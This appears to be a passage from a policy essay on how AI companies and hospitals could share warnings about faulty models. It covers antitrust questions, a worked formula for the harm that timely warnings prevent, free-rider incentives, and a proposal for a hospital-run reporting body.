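Cybersecurity has precedents for both agency guidance and a legal exemption. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities issued guidance that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and in 2015 Congress added an antitrust exemption for them. An exemption gives companies more certainty than guidance, which matters because a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses. But it could also protect companies that use safety talks as a cover for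 collusion.

Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't reduce anyone's output, and the Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use information make such exchanges easier to defend, so guidance is probably enough. An agreement to postpone a launch is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. If a government thinks a delay is necessary, it can order one so that competitors don't have to negotiate the terms among themselves.

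### When a shared warning prevents harm

Suppose m triage vendors use the same faulty model, and the fault harms k patients a day at each vendor's hospitals. One vendor notices after a days. The others would notice by themselves after b days, but a warning from the first vendor reaches them w days after its discovery. If a correction takes equally long either way, the warning spares

(m − 1) × k × (b − a − w)

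patients, as long as the last bracket is positive.

If ten vendors' products share a fault that affects two patients a day at each vendor, one vendor finds it on day 5 (a), and the others would find it themselves on day 40 (b), then a warning that takes two days to reach them spares 9 × 2 × 33, or 594 patients. A warning that takes 38 days would spare nobody, because the other vendors would have found the fault three days earlier. In the Medicare case, 38 days passed between OpenAI recording the breach and word reaching the prime minister's office. Even a timely warning helps only if it reaches someone who can change the product or stop using it.

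The formula counts only the other vendors' patients, so the vendor that sends a warning needs its own reason to send it. Suppose a warning costs its sender €100,000 in legal work and lost sales, and is worth €50,000 to each recipient. If ten vendors each find one fault and warn the others, each pays €100,000 and receives nine warnings worth €450,000 in total. Each vendor gains €350,000 by joining, but one that received the warnings and never sent any would gain €450,000.

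A closed group can expel such free riders if it catches them, but that is difficult unless an outsider can inspect members' records. Expulsion also cuts off the free rider's patients, who did nothing wrong, so warnings should go to everyone at risk, including hospitals and competitors outside the group. The group can reserve extra benefits for members, such as shared test cases and technical details too dangerous to publish. For the most serious faults, a legal duty to warn is safer than these incentives.

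Large companies can also control a joint body by deciding what counts as reportable. The Forum deliberately keeps its scope narrow, which helps its members exchange useful information. But its examples concern attacks and extreme dangers, and a gradual rise in missed heart attacks fits none of them well. Hospitals and patients would be more likely than large companies to make such a rise reportable, if they had seats and a budget for expert advice. Small vendors might also need help paying to join.

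A hospital association could collect the weekly figures for the triage assistant. It would have emergency doctors and patients on its board and access to the vendors' update records. It could publish the pooled error rates, with a note of anything a company had asked it to leave out, and send urgent warnings to every vendor that uses the model. If a vendor ignored a warning, the medical device regulator would step in. Hospitals would probably report mistakes more freely to a body that could not punish them, as in aviation.
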